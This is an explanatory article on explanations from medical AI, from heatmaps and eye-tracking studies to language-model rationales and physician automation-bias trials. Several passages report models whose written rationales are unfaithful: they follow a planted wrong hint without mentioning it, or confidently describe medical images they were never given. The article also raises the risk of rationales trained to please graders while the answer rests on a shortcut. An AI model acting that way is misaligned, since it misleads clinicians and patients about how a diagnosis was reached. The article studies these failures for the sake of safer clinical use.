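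The gain also doesn't show that the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors. In the 753 cases with usable eye-tracking data, they agreed with the AI 644 times in the first phase and 658 times in the second. Agreeing more often with a model that is usually right raises accuracy by itself. The dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests they were checking. But when the AI was wrong, the explanations made no significant difference to their eye movements.

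### What separates the helpful designs from the harmful ones

The results differ partly because the models did. Explanations were associated with better results when the model was usually right, as with the dermatologists and Jabbour's standard model, and did little or nothing to prevent harm when the model was biased. Explanations would produce the same pattern if they only persuaded clinicians to agree with the model, so a gain in overall accuracy is poor evidence that clinicians are catching errors. Developers should report clinicians' accuracy separately for cases the model gets wrong, and include enough of these cases to measure it.

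The form of the explanation probably also matters. A dermatologist told that a mole has a particular feature at a marked spot can look there and see whether the feature exists. A clinician shown a highlighted bone has nothing as specific to check. A written explanation can also be specific, but it is harder to verify without a mark on the image. This may be why Kayser and colleagues' participants resisted wrong suggestions better when they had both the text and the mark.

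Showing fewer explanations may also help. In an earlier study, Chanda and colleagues displayed every explanation the classifier produced, even those with low confidence, and found no significant gain over the AI's diagnosis alone. In the eye-tracking study, they displayed only the most confident explanation. They suggest that this reduced confusion and made the explanation shown more likely to be correct, though the later study also used a better classifier and a simpler task.

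Well-designed trials of these choices are scarce. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, the earlier brain-tumour study, the AI's answer raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

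Chapagai and colleagues advise a hospital that has a few hundred labelled cases of its own to use them to reset the model's thresholds and confidence scores, rather than to test whether plausible heatmaps accompany right answers there. In their data, acting on only the more confident half of positive calls lowered the share of false alarms at every site, by 6 to 14 percentage points.

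## When the explanation is written text

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, generate text one piece at a time, basing each piece on the text so far. Many also accept images. Given an X-ray and a question, such a model can return a diagnosis with a rationale, which is a written account of the evidence and steps that lead to the answer.

Unlike a heatmap, a written rationale lays out steps that a clinician can check one by one. Suppose the rationale is that the film shows a collapsed lung, that a collapsed lung can cause sudden breathlessness, and that this explains the patient's symptoms. She can check the first claim against the film, look up the second in a textbook, and judge whether the third follows.

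A model learns to write rationales from human-written text, so its rationales tend to mention whatever medical writing mentions. A model that relied on a chest drain to diagnose a collapsed lung could still describe the lung's edge, as a radiologist's report would. A rationale written before the diagnosis can influence it, because the model generates later text partly from earlier text, but the rationale can still leave out the evidence that mattered most. Clinicians can judge whether a rationale is medically correct, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it is faithful to how the model reached its diagnosis.

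### Grading the parts of a rationale

In an early study of this kind, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. They gave it 207 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and asked it to respond in three sections: describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties, who could refer to the journal's answer and explanation, graded every section as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

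GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's right answers (about 60 of 169) had a flaw in at least one section of the explanation.

| Section | Flawed, among right answers |
|---|---|
| Image description | 27.2% |
| Recalled knowledge | 8.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% |

In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified a severe form of syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease. In another, it chose the right explanation for an abnormal pupil but gave no sound reason for ruling out a similar condition with a very different cause.

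The percentages are uncertain because only one physician graded most questions. A second physician graded 34 of the questions. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.70 for reasoning, 0.56 for recalled knowledge and 0.47 for image descriptions, so the graders agreed least about the section with the most flaws. Physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws, which suggests that weaker graders may have missed some. However, that comparison covers only nine physicians, who graded different questions.

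### Rationales from newer models

Later studies have found similar flaws in newer models. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians graded the explanations models gave when checking electrocardiogram images for heart attacks. They judged 2 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations (5%) fully correct and 23 completely incorrect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, they judged 12 of 37 (32.4%) fully correct and 20 completely incorrect. These figures include explanations of wrong diagnoses, so they are not comparable with Jin and colleagues' 35.5%.

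*Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging* describes a right answer with a wrong reason. GPT-5 had to judge from a scan how far a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. In one of three cases that the researchers checked in detail, it gave the correct stage but counted a cancerous node in the abdomen that was not there. In another case, GPT-5 found the cancerous node when asked only for the stage, but missed it when also asked to explain its reasoning. A clinician who asks for a rationale afterwards may therefore get one for a different answer from the one she wanted explained.

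References are another part of a written answer that a clinician can check. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 159 of 203 orthopaedic examination questions correctly. The researchers checked the references in all 44 wrong answers and 44 of the right ones. They found invented or misrepresented references in 50% of the wrong answers and 15.9% of the right answers they checked.

A bad reference is therefore a useful but limited warning that an answer may be wrong. If the 44 right answers were typical of all 159, about 25 of the 159 right answers and 22 of the 44 wrong ones had a bad reference. Answers with a bad reference would then be right about 53% of the time, compared with 78% for all answers and 86% for those with sound references.

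Misreading images remains a common cause of errors. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) labels the errors in individual reasoning steps and attributes 69% of failures on critical steps to misreading or failing to extract information from the images. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested models on difficult radiology cases, where GPT-5 scored 30% and qualified radiologists 83%. It sorts the errors in the written reasoning into three groups:

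- errors of perception, such as missing an abnormality or putting it in the wrong place
- errors of interpretation, such as settling on a diagnosis too early
- errors of communication, where the summary contradicts the findings

A clinician can catch a contradiction by reading the text alone, but has to examine the image to catch an error of perception.

Some models have improved at describing image findings. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that few of the findings described by Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, received unfavourable ratings.

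### Performance before the final diagnosis

A correct final diagnosis can also hide weakness earlier in the work-up. When a patient first arrives, a doctor lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms, called a differential diagnosis, and uses the list to choose tests. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on this step and later ones, using 29 standard cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, from the first symptoms to the management plan.

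The models usually identified the final diagnosis correctly once they had the full case. The paper's main text gives no overall percentage, but Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports that every model was correct more than 90% of the time. But the failure rate on differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

The second figure may look worse than it is because a question could have several correct options, and a model failed unless it included all of them and no others. If a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the rest, it will get all ten right only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time and fail the other 80%. A doctor might still find an imperfect list useful, although it could omit a dangerous condition.

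Rao and colleagues also switched off optional reasoning settings, which may have lowered some scores. They conclude that the models settle on single answers too early. But the study measures the earlier stages of the work-up, not the reasons behind a correct final diagnosis, so it doesn't show how often those reasons were wrong.

### Withholding or swapping the image

If a rationale describes an image, the simplest test of its faithfulness is to withhold the image. A model that depends on the image should respond that it is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions, in medicine and other fields, about images they had not supplied. All the recent models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

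The researchers also repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that they had not provided. The diagnoses often included urgent conditions such as heart attack and melanoma. If an upload fails in a hospital, a doctor could therefore get an alarming report on an image the model never received.

Withholding the images can also show how much a model's test score depends on them. Across six sets of test questions, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images, and the share tended to be higher on the medical sets. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray question set with the images removed. On new questions from the set, it outperformed the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations described X-rays it could not see, and some were indistinguishable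 from the reference explanations.

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. But a high score and a convincing description are not evidence that it does. The researchers suggest comparing the model's responses with and without the image. If the responses barely change, the model is not basing its description on the image.

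GPT-5.1 was less accurate on most kinds of question when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without comment. The first method could lead a developer to underestimate how well a model does without images, so the second is better.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still scored 37.7% without the images, compared with 66.3% with them and 20% for guessing. It may have memorised some questions or learned which answers are common. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images, mostly because it declined to answer, which is the safer response in a clinic.

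For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues also replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers interpret this as reliance on learned links between images and answers instead of real understanding, though they note that the new images may have been harder to read.

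The result also shows that the images substantially affected the answers. If GPT-5 had repeated its earlier answers, the 83.3% that were right would have become wrong, and it could have scored at most 16.7%. The test is therefore better evidence that GPT-5 reads images unreliably than that it ignores them. To test the rationale as well, an auditor would check whether the written description changes with the image.

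### Adding a hint or removing the evidence

Another test is to add a cue that should not decide the answer and check whether the rationale mentions it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 written questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, then added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Mentioned the hint |
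|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

Two of the models gave medical reasons for the hinted answer and left out the hint, so their explanations were unfaithful. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its rationales but still gave the hinted answer in most cases. Following the hint is not unreasonable in itself, because these models are trained to take account of what users tell them. But a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis might influence a model in a similar way, and a doctor reading the rationale would not know that it had.

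A subtler cue had little effect. The researchers put three worked examples before each question, all with the correct answer in position B. When B was wrong in the new question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time.

Afolabi and colleagues required each step of a rationale to quote the words in the question that it relied on. They also blacked out the quoted passages one at a time and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

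This doesn't prove that the other 90% of steps were unfaithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations and points out that removing one step cannot distinguish unnecessary evidence from redundant evidence. If a patient has a fever, a productive cough and crackling sounds in the chest, a doctor might still diagnose pneumonia if any one of them were missing. Occlusion has the same weakness when an X-ray carries two hospital marks, because covering one leaves the other visible. Removing several findings together would be a better test.

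Removals slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models, so they spoiled more answers than they corrected. The researchers report that removals helped more often than they harmed, and take this as a likely sign of unfaithfulness, but their comparison is misleading because it uses rates for groups of very different sizes. GPT-5 had answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. Its reported scores imply that removals spoiled about 5% of the right answers (about five) and corrected about 33% of the wrong ones (about three). The hint test is stronger evidence of unfaithful rationales.

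### Training on graded steps

Clinicians' grades can also become part of a model's training. If developers reward only right answers, a rationale that misreads the image and reaches the right diagnosis by luck earns as much as a sound one. Grading each step lets them reward the sound one more:

1. Clinicians mark each step in a large number of rationales as right or wrong.
2. Developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict these marks.
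3. The diagnostic model writes several rationales for each new case, and the reward model scores their steps.
4. Developers adjust the diagnostic model so that it produces high-scoring rationales more often, a form of reinforcement learning.

Suppose two rationales each reach the correct diagnosis in three steps. The reward model gives every step of the first a score of 0.9, but it gives the second 0.2 for the image description and 0.9 for the other two steps (these scores are invented). Multiplying the scores gives 0.73 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so training favours the first even though both diagnoses are correct.

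*Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reports doctors' grades for the reasoning of DeepMedix-R1, a medical model trained by reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model. DeepMedix-R1 scored higher for completeness (0.86 against 0.77), but both models scored 0.75 for correctness. The doctors preferred DeepMedix-R1's reasoning overall in 74% of comparisons, which shows that doctors can prefer a rationale that is more complete but no more correct. They graded finished models, so these figures do not measure how using doctors' grades in training would affect a model.

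Training on grades carries the same risk as training a network to produce better heatmaps, because the model can learn to write steps that doctors approve of while its answer still depends on a shortcut. Developers should therefore repeat the tests with missing images, swapped images and hints, using cases kept out of training.

### Whether physicians catch errors in written advice

In Kayser and colleagues' study, text-only explanations made readers of chest X-rays more likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestions. Later trials with language models suggest a similar effect.

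*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

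Three other physicians, who did not know each participant's group, scored the participants' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

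These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points and the rate of correct first choices by about 37 points in the cases where they occurred.

The trial is good evidence that training and the freedom to ignore the advice do not prevent this kind of harm. But it had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may come from help the second group did not receive, rather than from mistakes the wrong advice caused.

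Citations can make written advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians judged that a source given with the advice supported it, they adopted correct advice more often (77% against 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35% against 92%). Some may have judged a source supportive because the advice had already convinced them.

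*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes 50 cases in which physicians rejected an AI system's reasoning as circular or invented. In 49 of them, they also declined to rank its answer first. This protects patients when the answer is wrong, but Jin and colleagues' results show that a right answer can also have a flawed rationale. A physician who finds a flaw should therefore reconsider the case from the original evidence instead of just discarding the answer.

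A warning from outside the model's written explanation may help physicians more than reading the explanation more closely. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with advice from GPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on how three other language models rated the advice. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw both signals, it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light could also fail if the other models make the same mistake as GPT-5.1.
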